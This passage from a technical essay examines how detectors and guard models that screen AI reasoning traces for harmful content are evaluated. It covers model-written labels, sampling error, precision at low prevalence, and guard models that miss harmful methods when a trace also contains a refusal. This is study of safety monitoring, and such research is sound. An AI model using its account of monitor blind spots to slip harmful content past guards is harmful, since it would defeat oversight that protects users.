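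### Evidence that exists in the text

Wu and colleagues asked their labelling models to quote the passage that justified each label. They took 1,993 prompts from a collection of attacks and a collection of real conversations, and ran each through four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E4B, and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. Of the 7,972 outputs, they kept 5,000 and dropped those with a missing trace or answer.

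DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5 then read each prompt, trace and answer together and labelled each of the three parts safe or unsafe, with the majority deciding the label. Quotations were kept only if they matched the source exactly and came from a model that had voted with the majority. When no quotation was kept for a part, people labelled that part again.

Three models voting on two labels always produce a majority, so Wu and colleagues never send a label to people because the models disagree. They accept a 2–1 verdict if at least one of the two models in the majority correctly copied the passage it quoted as evidence, but they send even a unanimous and obviously correct verdict to people if all three models changed a word. People therefore review labels because of copying errors, which have little to do with whether a label is doubtful. The paper does not report how many parts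 people relabelled. The prompt also tells the models to return an empty list of evidence when the user's input is safe, so if the rule were applied literally, every safe prompt would have gone to people.

Requiring an exact match is useful because it stops models from inventing passages, but it doesn't test whether the quoted passage is the harmful one. In the cinema example, "This is illegal" would pass as evidence that the trace is unsafe, because those words are in it. "A friend with a ticket could open one" would fail because the trace has "a friend who has a ticket", even though the quote points directly to the harmful part.

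One of the benchmark's cases has this problem. A trace lists ways of intimidating people, such as guilt trips and playing on fear. The labelling models marked it unsafe, and their evidence includes sentences about having a list and needing to structure it, which contain nothing a reader could misuse. The guard model YuFeng-XGuard classed the trace as a general discussion of psychology. Wu and colleagues present that as a failure, but a careful person could agree with the guard model.

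A quotation is even weaker evidence for a safe label, because one passage cannot show that the remaining 2,000 words are harmless. The labelling models must still quote something from every trace they label safe.

Reading the prompt, trace and answer together may also have affected the labels. A firm refusal in the answer could make a labelling model less likely to label the trace as harmful. The guard models that Wu and colleagues test on traces receive only the prompt and the trace, so they may score lower for not matching labels that were influenced by the answer.

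Wu and colleagues had people re-annotate 1,000 items, with a kappa of 0.84. The new labels covered all three parts, as well as the attack strategy and the risk category. This is a much better check because it compares labels for the same items, the sample is random, and nothing suggests that these items influenced the prompt. HarmThoughts has no such check. If the kappa of 0.84 holds for traces, people agreed with the benchmark on about 92% of them, and about 400 of the 5,000 trace labels would differ from a person's.

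The kappa of 0.84 may not hold for traces, though. Wu and colleagues do not specify which labels it covers, and if it pools all of them, high agreement on easy prompts could hide lower agreement on difficult traces. They also do not report how many annotators there were or how well they agreed with each other, so readers cannot tell whether 0.84 is close to the best agreement two people could reach. They give no figure for how much the annotators' evidence overlapped with the models'.

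### When models write the answer key

A detector's score on HarmThoughts or TRACE measures how often it agrees with the models that wrote the labels. If those models make mistakes at random, every good detector loses some points, but the ranking of detectors mostly stays the same. For example, a perfect detector would score 92% against labels that are 8% wrong. Mistakes that a detector shares with the labeling models are worse because they can reverse the ranking.

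Suppose a model labels 1,000 traces and gets 80 wrong. Detector A's errors are independent of the model's, while Detector B resembles the model and gets most of the same traces wrong.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 920 correctly labelled traces | 92 | 80 |
| Errors on the 80 mislabelled traces | 8 | 60 |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy against the model's labels | 83.6% | 90.0% |

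Detector B is 4 points worse but appears more than 6 points better because every error it shares with the labelling model counts as a success.

There is some evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Taking a vote among several strong models therefore offers less protection against mistakes than the number of voters suggests.

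In TRACE, one of the three labelling models is a Qwen model, and guard models built on Qwen get the best scores. Wu and colleagues credit the size and ability of the underlying models. Their explanation may well be right, since several of these guard models also had far more training data than the others, and Qwen3.5-Plus needs a second vote to decide a label. But scores against model-written labels cannot rule out errors shared by the Qwen labeller and the Qwen-based guard models. Wu and colleagues could test for this by rescoring all 18 guard models on the 1,000 instances that people have already labelled. If the ranking stayed the same, there would be much less reason to worry about shared errors.

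HarmThoughts has a more direct form of the problem, because Kakkar and colleagues fine-tune detectors on Claude's labels and then score them against more of Claude's labels. Claude followed a rule that a trace's opening sentence is nearly always intent assessment, so a detector that learns this rule scores higher whether or not people would label the sentence that way. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning must come from recognising the roles better, and some probably comes from imitating Claude, but the scores do not show how much comes from each.

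### Testing a model as one annotator among several

Kakkar and colleagues could get a first estimate of Claude's accuracy from the labels they already have. They would remove one of the 13 traces from the prompt, have Claude label it with the other 12 as examples, compare the result with the human labels, and repeat this for each trace. At about two cents per trace, this would cost less than a dollar. The estimate would be somewhat too high because the definitions were fitted to the same traces. A better test needs new traces that were not used to write the definitions or the prompt, and annotators who cannot see the model's labels. It should also include extra sentences from the rare roles and report results for each role.

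A model can score fairly well against the majority label whether it agrees with all the experts equally or follows one of them more closely. On the ReasoningShield pilot set, two experts probably agreed with each other on about 86% of items. If the models' vote also agreed with each expert on about 86% of items, its labels would resemble those of a fourth expert. If it agreed with one expert on 95% and with the other two on 80%, its labels would mainly reflect that one expert's view of where danger begins.

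Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn this comparison into a formal procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items. Suppose they are Ana, Ben and Carl. The test first leaves Ana out and asks, for each item, whether the model or Ana is closer to what Ben and Carl chose. Let $\rho_{\text{model}}$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and $\rho_{\text{Ana}}$ the share on which Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The model beats Ana if a significance test supports

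$$\rho_{\text{model}}>\rho_{\text{Ana}}-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the time and money that the model saves. The test then leaves out Ben, and then Carl, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

Suppose that on 100 traces the model and Ana tie on 80, the model is closer on 8, and Ana is closer on 12. Then $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is 0.88 and $\rho_{\text{Ana}}$ is 0.92. Calderon and colleagues suggest subtracting an allowance from the person's score: 0.2 for experts, because they are expensive, and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, the threshold is 0.72. The model exceeds it by 0.16, or 3.6 standard errors, and so counts as beating Ana. With an allowance of 0.1, the threshold is 0.82, and the model exceeds it by only 0.06, or 1.3 standard errors, which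 is not enough.

So the verdict can depend on the allowance, and the suggested values are highest where the human labels are best. An allowance of 0.2 may be reasonable for sorting customer reviews, but it seems too generous for labels used to judge whether a detector catches bomb-making instructions. A model can also pass by doing well on common, easy items while missing most of the rare ones. Passing shows only that the model can replace one annotator on a panel, not that its labels can serve as the truth.

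Even so, the test would improve on what the three datasets report. Li and colleagues have three expert labels for every pilot item and could run it immediately. Kakkar and colleagues have four labels per sentence and could run it with the leave-one-out labels, but they would need to treat each trace, rather than each sentence, as the unit, because several hundred sentences from a handful of traces are not independent observations.

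A labelling model that passes on one kind of text may still fail on another. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested models that researchers commonly use as safety judges. They found that changing the style of the text could raise the share of harmful items the judges missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Reasoning traces vary widely in style between models, so the people who check a labelling model should label traces from every model in the dataset. The ReasoningShield pilot did not do this for the training set, because it included no traces from open-weight models.

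## What a small expert-labelled sample can establish

Even if experts label a few hundred traces without a mistake, a detector's score on those traces will differ from its score on all the traces it is meant to monitor, because another few hundred would contain a different mix of easy and hard cases. This difference is called sampling error. Researchers can estimate it from the sample, but many don't. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes an informal search for psychology articles that used language models and reported precision, recall or F1. Fewer than half of those articles gave any measure of uncertainty.

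### Intervals for a check of 200 traces

Li and colleagues checked by hand whether detectors find the right evidence. They chose 200 traces (80 safe, 60 potentially harmful and 60 harmful) and had three models write an analysis of each one. A risky trace counted as a hit if reviewers found that the analysis cited at least one element that supported the verdict. A safe trace counted as a false attribution if the analysis described harmless text as risky. ReasoningShield-3B, the larger of the two guard models that Li and colleagues trained, had 107 hits in the 120 risky traces (89.2%) and no false attributions in the 80 safe ones.

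The textbook way to put a range around 89.2% is the Wald interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and gives 84% to 95%. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1, because it takes the standard error from the observed rate as if that were the true one. The Wilson interval tries out every possible true rate and keeps those for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors. For *k* hits in *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, its ends are

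$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For 107 hits in 120, the Wilson interval is 0.880 ± 0.056, or about 82% to 94%. Its midpoint is slightly below the observed 89.2% because the formula in effect adds about two hits and two misses to the sample. The choice of formula matters more in smaller samples. For a recall of 0.88 measured on 30 harmful items, Anglin gets 0.76 to 1.00 with the Wald formula and 0.72 to 0.96 with Wilson.

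The Wald interval fails completely on the safe traces. No false attributions means a standard error of zero, and so an interval from 0% to 0%. The exact bound starts instead from the chance of such a clean result. If the true rate is *u*, the chance of seeing no false attribution in *n* safe traces is $(1-u)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves this chance at 5% is

$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 80 traces this is 3.7%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives almost the same answer. So the clean result is compatible with a false attribution in about one in 27 safe traces.

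Li and colleagues ran the same check on Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, which had a hit rate of 62.5% (Wilson interval 54% to 71%) and made false attributions on three of the 80 safe traces. ReasoningShield-3B is clearly better at finding evidence, but it is much less clear that it makes fewer false attributions. Both models were tested on the same traces, so only the three on which they differ help compare their false-attribution rates. If the two models were equally prone to this error, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three errors were Qwen's. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which tests error detectors on mathematics problems, likewise compares detectors on the same items and never subtracts one detector's interval from another's.

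Potentially harmful traces also make up a larger share of the risky traces in this sample of 200 (half) than in the test set (about a third). Li and colleagues give one hit rate for both grades combined, so all 13 misses could be in either grade. After reweighting to the test set's mix, the hit rate would be 92% if all the missed traces were potentially harmful and 86% if they were all harmful.

These formulas do not work for F1, which is not a single proportion, so analysts use the bootstrap instead. They draw a sample of the same size from the original with replacement, so some items repeat and others are left out, and recompute F1. They do this at least a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the original sample contains no misses, neither does any redrawn sample, and the interval for recall shrinks to a single point at 100%. To prevent this, Anglin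 adds one or two made-up items to each of the four outcomes (hit, miss, false alarm, correct pass) before resampling. In Anglin's simulations, the Wald interval and the plain bootstrap were the least accurate methods.

Some published measures of spread leave out sampling error. Li and colleagues ran each detector five times and found a standard deviation of 0.22 points for ReasoningShield-3B's F1 on traces, which they present as confirmation that its gains are statistically significant. But all five runs used the same traces, so the figure reflects only the randomness in the model's output. The guard model WildGuard gives the same output every time, so its standard deviation is zero, but its F1 is still uncertain because the test set is a sample. If a detector's recall on the test set's 962 unsafe traces were 93% (an invented figure), its standard error from sampling would be 0.8 points.

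### Precision when harm is rare

In the 200-trace check, 60% of traces are risky. In ordinary traffic the share will be far lower. Let *R* be recall, *F* the false positive rate and *π* the prevalence. Out of *N* traces, *πN* are harmful and the detector flags *RπN* of them. It also flags *F*(1 − *π*)*N* of the harmless ones. Precision is the first group as a share of both:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{R\pi}{R\pi+F(1-\pi)}$$

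Suppose the detector's recall is 89.2% and its false positive rate is 3.7%, the upper bound. This is a loose reading, because the reviewers judged explanations, not verdicts. If 1% of traces were harmful, a figure chosen only for illustration, 10,000 traces would contain 100 harmful ones. The detector would flag 89 of these and 366 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so precision would be about 20%, and about four in five alarms would be false. The 80 safe traces are also compatible with a false positive rate of zero, which is what the reviewers saw, and precision would then be 100%.

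The next table keeps recall at 89.2% and varies the other two inputs, which are invented apart from the 3.7%.

| Prevalence | Precision if *F* = 3.7% | Precision if *F* = 1% | Precision if *F* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 73% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 20% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

The three detectors would look almost identical on a set like the one in the check. At a prevalence of 0.1%, however, about half of the best detector's flags are correct, while nearly all of the worst detector's flags are wrong.

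The true false positive rate of ReasoningShield-3B may well be above 3.7%. In a separate breakdown by grade, Li and colleagues report that it classifies 89.6% of safe traces correctly, so it flags the other 10.4%. At that rate, the chance of no false alarms in 80 randomly chosen safe traces would be less than 1 in 5,000. Either a false attribution is a narrower kind of error than a false alarm, or the 80 traces were unusually easy. With a false positive rate of 10.4%, precision at 1% prevalence would be 8%.

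To show that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, experts would need to label about 3,000 safe traces, and the detector would have to flag none of them. A provider can estimate an upper limit from its own traffic without any expert labelling. If its detector flags 0.2% of all traffic, the false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.2%, even if every alarm is false. Measuring precision in use also takes little expert time, because experts only need to read a sample of the flagged traces.

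A detector's precision can change after deployment. An earlier analysis for *Auditing the Judge* set each detector's threshold on training data so that all had the same precision. Prevalence and scores had shifted in the test data, so the precisions no longer matched and the recalls could not be compared. The researchers then had every detector flag the same number of items, which also suits a provider whose reviewers can read, for example, 500 traces a day. Accuracy is of little use here, since at 1% prevalence a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when harmless records dominate, accuracy can be high while a predictor misses much of the risk.

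### Misses in text that nobody reads

Recall is harder to measure than precision because the misses are in text that the detector did not flag. Experts can count the misses in a benchmark such as ReasoningShield's test set because they have read all of it, but in deployment nobody has read all the text.

In an invented case, 100 of 10,000 sentences are harmful, and a detector flags 150 sentences, including 80 of the harmful ones. Experts read all 150 flagged sentences and correctly find a precision of 53%. To estimate recall, which is actually 80%, they also read 200 of the 9,850 unflagged sentences, chosen at random. Only 20 of the 9,850 are harmful, so the chance that the experts find none is about 66%.

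If they find no harmful sentences in the 200, their best estimate of recall is 100%. But the exact upper bound on the rate of harmful sentences among the unflagged ones is then 1.5%, or 146 misses, so recall could be as low as 80 / (80 + 146), or 35%. If they find one, it represents 49 sentences, and the estimate drops to 62%. If they find two, the estimate drops to 45%. The possible estimates closest to the true recall of 80% are therefore 62% and 100%.

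Reading more sentences helps slowly. A better approach uses the detector's scores, since most detectors output a number and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. In stratified sampling, the analyst divides the unflagged sentences into groups by score and samples each group separately. Suppose that the 850 sentences with the highest scores below the threshold contain 18 of the 20 misses, and the other 9,000 contain two. (These numbers are also invented.) The experts read 100 sentences from each group. A miss in the upper group stands for 8.5 sentences and a miss in the lower group for 90. If $N_h$ is the size of a group, $n_h$ the number that experts read and $m_h$ the number of misses among those, the estimated total is

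$$\hat M=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{m_h}{n_h}$$

With 200 sentences drawn at random from all the unflagged text, the standard error of this total is about 31 misses. Drawing 100 from each group instead reduces it to about 18, and random sampling would need 600 sentences to match that.

Score-weighted sampling does the same without groups, by giving each sentence its own chance of selection, which is higher for higher scores. Each miss counts as one divided by that chance, so a miss that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100. The estimate is correct on average for any set of chances, as long as none is zero. If the scores are accurate probabilities of harm, the standard error is smallest when the chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the score, so that a sentence 100 times as likely to be harmful has 10 times the chance of being read.

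Both methods depend on the detector giving somewhat raised scores to the harmful sentences it misses. If it gives low scores to an unfamiliar type of harm, the misses are in the low-scoring group, from which the experts read least. In the example, finding no harm in 100 low-scoring sentences is still consistent with a rate of 3%, or about 265 misses, which is a weaker guarantee than the random sample of 200 gave. Scores from a second detector of a different type would help, because the analyst could then sample more heavily where the two disagree.

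The same asymmetry between precision and recall appears in work on classifying security incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a ranking of security risks with a large collection of reported incidents, sorted into categories by a classifier. People verified 323 of the classifier's decisions to help measure precision, but had to judge 1,200 incidents drawn from all levels of the collection to measure recall. Precision ranged from 13% to 93% across categories, so a single pooled figure would have been a poor guide to any one category.

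### 691 sentences from 13 traces

The formulas so far treat items as independent, but sentences in the same trace aren't. They share a topic, a writing style and usually a plan, so a detector that misinterprets the plan will misclassify many of them together.

The intraclass correlation *ρ* measures this. It is 0 if knowing that the detector got one sentence right reveals nothing about the others in that trace, and 1 if the detector always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. With *n* sentences in total and *m* per trace, the sample is worth

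$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent sentences. Kakkar and colleagues have human labels for 691 sentences from 13 traces, or about 53 per trace. They don't report a correlation. With an invented value of 0.1, the denominator is 6.2 and the 691 sentences are worth about 111. At 0.01 they would be worth about 450, and at 0.3 only about 42.

Suppose a detector labels 80% of the 691 sentences correctly. If the sentences were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 80% ± 3 points. With an effective sample size of 111 sentences, it is ± 7 points. This is still too narrow, because the estimate of how much traces vary comes from only 13 traces. Anglin found that analysts must correct for both the effective number of items and the small number of groups. Replacing the critical value of 1.96 with 2.18, the value for 13 groups, widens the interval to ± 8 points.

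An analyst can account for clustering without assuming a correlation by bootstrapping whole traces. The analyst draws 13 traces with replacement, keeps every sentence in each, computes the score and repeats. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) resamples papers 5,000 times in this way when measuring how many planted errors AI reviewers find in them. Errors in the same scientific paper share its style and subject, so a reviewer that catches one is more likely to catch another. Resampling can't add types of trace that the sample lacks, though, and with only 13 traces the intervals tend to be too narrow.

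The right unit to resample is sometimes larger than a trace. The 1,018 traces in HarmThoughts come from 916 prompts, and two models that answer the same prompt will often describe the same method. Kakkar and colleagues therefore assigned sentences to training or test by prompt. Confidence intervals should also be computed by resampling prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of defences against attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, resamples by the harmful behaviour the attacker seeks.

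Long traces can also dominate a pooled score. OpenThinker-7B produced a third of the traces in HarmThoughts but 47% of the sentences, because its traces average 80 sentences and those of DeepSeek-R1-32B average 39. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which labelled each step that AI agents took on reasoning problems, reports an extreme case. In one group of failed attempts, checking earlier work made up 26.7% of all steps but only 3.4% when every attempt had equal weight, because a single attempt supplied 211 of the 217 checking steps. Researchers who report a sentence-level score should therefore also give the average score per trace.

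Even 691 sentences are too few for rare labels. Refusal suppression makes up 0.52% of the labels in HarmThoughts, so a sample of that size should contain about four examples. A detector that caught all four could still have a true recall of only 47%. To collect 100 examples, people would have to label about 19,000 sentences, or nearly 350 traces.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Suppose the sample is large and representative, 10% of its sentences are harmful, and the experts mislabel a random 5% of both the harmful and the harmless sentences. Both percentages are invented. Of 1,000 sentences, 100 are harmful, and the experts label 95 of these as harmful and 5 as safe. Of the 900 harmless sentences, they label 45 as harmful.

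Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are harmful, and experts mislabel 5% of the harmful sentences and 5% of the harmless ones. They label 140 sentences as harmful, including 45 harmless ones. A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 harmful sentences, so its measured precision is 95% (95 of 100), its measured recall is 68% (95 of 140), and its F1 is 79%. Recall is lower because there are nine times as many harmless sentences as harmful ones, so experts have more chances to mislabel a sentence as harmful. At the same error rate, both measures would be 95% if half the sentences were harmful, but measured recall would be 16% if only 1% were.

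The Rogan-Gladen correction undoes this kind of error if its size is known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the way a noisy labeller arrives at its total. Let *θ* be the true share of harmful items, *R* the labeller's recall and *F* its false positive rate. The share that it calls harmful is

$$p=R\theta+F(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-F}{R-F}$$

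In the example, 14% of sentences are labelled harmful, *R* is 0.95 and *F* is 0.05. The correction gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 10%, which is the true prevalence.

Analysts can also correct a detector's precision and recall by applying the correction separately to flagged and unflagged sentences. Of the flagged sentences, 95% are labelled harmful, which corrects to 100%. Of the 900 unflagged sentences, 45 (5%) are labelled harmful, which corrects to 0%. Corrected precision and recall are therefore both 100%.

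This correction works only under strong assumptions. The labeller must make errors at the same rate in the data being corrected as in the data used to measure *R* and *F*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction partly because it tolerates a shift between the two datasets. It does tolerate a change in prevalence, since *R* and *F* each describe only one of the two classes, but not a change in the harmful text itself, such as when a new model writes in a different style. To correct a detector's score, the analyst must also assume that the labeller's errors are unrelated to the detector's, because the correction does not remove the advantage of a detector that shares the labeller's mistakes.

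The correction is also very sensitive to *F* when harm is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier to decide whether comments from two reviewers are similar. On its calibration data, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of 94 other pairs similar. If it called a hypothetical 10% of new pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8%. But the Wilson interval for 3 in 94 runs from about 1% to 9%, and varying only *F* across that range changes the corrected share from 10% to 1%. If the classifier called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula would give a negative share, which the study sets to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, it had only three labels from which to estimate one of the error rates.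 Three of the four corrected figures for that catalogue were negative, and the study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

Analysts should therefore include the uncertainty in *R* and *F* in the final interval. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does this by drawing 200,000 sets of plausible values for the three inputs and applying the correction to each. The resulting interval for a difference between two experimental conditions included zero, so the study did not treat the corrected difference as a finding.

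Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap labels from a model with a few from experts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues as a source for the method. The model labels all *N* items. Experts label a random sample of *n* items, on which the analyst measures how far the model is off on average:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

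Here *f* is the model's label and *y* the expert's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In an invented example, the model labels 10,000 sentences and calls 14% of them harmful. Experts label 400 sentences and find 40 harmful. The model calls 56 of the same 400 harmful, with 20 false alarms and 4 misses. The second term is (40 − 56) / 400, or −4 points, which brings the estimate down from 14% to 10%, with an interval of about ± 2.5 points. The 400 expert labels alone would also give 10%, with an interval of ± 2.9 points. The model's 10,000 labels add about as much information as 170 more expert labels, which is useful but perhaps less than one would hope. The gain depends on how closely the model's labels match the experts', and if they match poorly enough, the interval is wider than it would be with the expert labels alone.

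Unlike Rogan-Gladen, this method does not require the model's error rates to be the same everywhere, because experts measure its errors on the same data that the estimate covers. The items they label must be a random sample of that data. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* could not use the method because the 288 items in its audit were separate from the 300 items its estimate covered. Using the audit to correct the estimate would have required assuming that the model's error rates were the same in both sets.

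### When the score depends on the expert

Both corrections treat the experts' labels as the truth. A natural way to allow for disagreement is to assume that each expert sees the true label but sometimes records the wrong one by mistake. On ReasoningShield's test set, pairs of experts probably agreed on about 88% of traces when choosing only between safe and unsafe. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes of this kind, each expert would be wrong on about 6.6% of traces and the majority vote of three experts on only 1.2%, which would be accurate enough for almost any purpose.

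If experts slip at random and equally often, as in this model, a detector should get about the same score against each of them. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) had two experts judge whether an AI counsellor's replies were harmful in 100 simulated counselling dialogues, and compared their verdicts with a language-model judge's. The judge's precision was 93.8% against one expert and 81.8% against the other. The reported percentages imply that the first expert called about 82 of 91 dialogues harmful, and the second about 67 of 90. Random slips would hardly produce a gap of that size, so the second expert has a higher threshold for calling a dialogue harmful.

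Zhou and colleagues also found that the score depends on which expert's labels are used as the reference. Two people and a language model looked for 17 types of error in 42 records of AI agents at work. The model's recall was 0.549 (interval 0.451 to 0.644) against one person's labels and 0.752 (interval 0.686 to 0.815) against the other's. The intervals, which come from resampling whole problems, do not overlap, so either one alone would understate the uncertainty in the recall.

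More data cannot settle such a difference. If Ana grades partial information as harmful and Ben does not, labelling ten times as many traces will only measure their disagreement more precisely. A third expert will break the tie, but the result then depends on which expert is chosen. The disagreements also cluster in borderline traces, where detectors are also most likely to err, so label errors and detector errors are correlated and the Rogan-Gladen correction does not apply. In the cinema example, the experts label "This is illegal" differently because they are applying different rules, not because any of them is making a mistake.

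Researchers could report the detector's score against each expert's labels as well as against the majority label. They could also count how many labels would have to change before a conclusion no longer held. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, one difference between two conditions would fall to zero if 7 of 600 labels changed, while another would take 50 changes. Experts disagreed on an estimated 400 or more of the 2,200 labels in ReasoningShield's test set, so a lead that depends on a few dozen labels is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

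### How many items experts would have to read

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats recall as accuracy on the harmful items alone, so the number of harmful items is the effective sample size. If a detector catches 80% of harmful items, the expert-labelled sample must include 60 harmful items for a Wilson interval of ±10 points and 245 for ±5 points. The paper's more cautious formula, which holds for any true recall, would require 185 and 738.

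The rarer harmful traces are, the more traces experts must read to find enough of them. Benchmark builders avoid most of this reading by collecting risky prompts, which is why 44% of ReasoningShield's test set is unsafe. Recall measured on such a set applies to real traffic only if the harmful traces in both are similar, and known attack prompts may have little in common with what users ask. To measure recall on its own traffic, a provider has to sample that traffic, ideally with sampling weighted by the detector's score.

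Experts need more harmful sentences if sentences from the same trace are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, they would need about 1,165 instead of 245. A trace in HarmThoughts contains about 39 harmful sentences on average, so they could find 1,165 in about 30 traces.

The table assumes independent items, error-free labels and a hypothetical true recall of 80%. The last column shows what experts would learn from 500 random items if the sample contained the expected number of harmful items and the detector caught 80% of them.

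| Prevalence | Random items for ± 10 points | Random items for ± 5 points | Interval on recall from 500 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 490 | 75% to 84% |
| 10% | 600 | 2,450 | 67% to 89% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 24,500 | 38% to 96% |
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 245,000 | usually none, as the sample contains no harmful item |

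## Experiments with guard models on whole traces

A guard model receives a request and a text in a fixed template and returns a verdict on the text. The template for LlamaGuard, a series of guard models from Meta, lists 14 kinds of unsafe content, gives the conversation, and ends with an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. To test LlamaGuard on a reasoning trace, researchers put the trace where the answer would normally go. The model processes the whole trace, computes a probability for each of the two words, and normally outputs the more likely one. This single verdict applies to the entire trace, which may be perhaps 3,000 tokens long and contain only two harmful sentences.

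Developers train most guard models on short answers, which usually either help or refuse. A trace, like the cinema one, often does both. Because short answers rarely contain a refusal next to a usable method, a guard trained on them may classify a whole trace as safe when it contains a refusal. Li and colleagues give much the same explanation, and also found that words such as "wait" and "however" are far more common in unsafe traces than in unsafe answers.

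### From answers to traces

Li and colleagues measured the effect on their pilot set using four generations of LlamaGuard, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service, and published the results for outputs of three commercial models. F1 was lower on traces in all 18 comparisons, by 16 points on average. LlamaGuard-4's F1 on the outputs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 45.3 to 23.0.

Even the scores on answers are poor. The set is roughly half unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 66.7. LlamaGuard-4 scores 45.3 on Claude's answers and 23.0 on Claude's traces. If it raised few false alarms, it caught about 30% of the unsafe answers and about 13% of the unsafe traces. Its F1 averages 69.3 on two public sets of answers, so it falls about as much from public answers to Claude's answers as from Claude's answers to Claude's traces.

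Length does not explain the Claude result. These traces average only 228 tokens, and the guards caught just 4% to 36% of the unsafe traces that had 128 tokens or fewer. Li and colleagues noticed that Claude often treats a harmful request as a question about medicine or workplace safety while including details that someone could misuse.

Wu and colleagues ran 18 guard models on TRACE and found average F1 scores of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on traces. The best guard on traces, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 88.3, 86.1 and 84.3. Most guards again did worst on traces, but the average drop from answers to traces was 4 points, a quarter of the drop in the pilot.

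TRACE includes many newer guards, which accounts for part of the difference. The next table covers only the five guards that both teams tested. The pilot scores are averages over the three commercial models.

| Guard model | Pilot answers | Pilot traces | TRACE answers | TRACE traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-1 | 38.5 | 11.9 | 34.7 | 24.3 |
| LlamaGuard-2 | 43.1 | 28.4 | 63.4 | 63.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3 (8B) | 38.7 | 29.0 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
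| LlamaGuard-4 | 41.6 | 23.7 | 62.9 | 50.7 |
| WildGuard | 62.2 | 42.5 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
| Average | 44.8 | 27.1 | 59.4 | 52.3 |

These five guards lose 18 points in the pilot and 7 in TRACE. The rest of the difference probably comes from the models that wrote the traces. Wu and colleagues used only open-weight models, two of them edited to suppress refusals. An edited model that describes a method is less likely to retract it at the end, so TRACE presumably contains fewer of the mixed traces that mislead guards. On the traces from open models in ReasoningShield's test set, the same five guards average 58, fairly close to their 52 in TRACE. The larger gap in the pilot therefore applies to traces from commercial models.

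The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) suggests that the drop also depends heavily on the guard. The team ran reasoning models on questions from BeaverTails and had people label the outputs. WildGuard scored 13 points lower on these outputs than on ordinary BeaverTails answers, and LlamaGuard-4 scored 9 points lower, but LlamaGuard-3 scored 4 points higher. The two smaller versions of the team's own guard, Qwen3Guard, dropped by less than 3 points. Its training data include outputs of reasoning models, which may have helped. On TRACE, however, the three versions of Qwen3Guard score 8 to 11 points lower on traces than on answers, so training on some traces does not guarantee good results on traces from elsewhere.

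### How Li and colleagues trained ReasoningShield

Li and colleagues built ReasoningShield specifically for traces. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in two stages on the 7,000 traces that three language models had graded.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, used the 4,358 traces on which all three models had agreed. The model receives the instructions *I*, the question *Q* and the trace *T*, and learns to produce a written analysis *A* followed by a judgement *J* of 0, 0.5 or 1. Training minimises the average of

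$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\log P_\theta(A,J\mid I,Q,T)$$

which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the analysis and grade in the training data. Li and colleagues made three passes over the data.

The second stage used the 2,642 disputed traces. Each comes with an analysis whose grade matches the final label, $(A^+,J^+)$, and one whose grade does not, $(A^-,J^-)$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the matching one by minimising the average of

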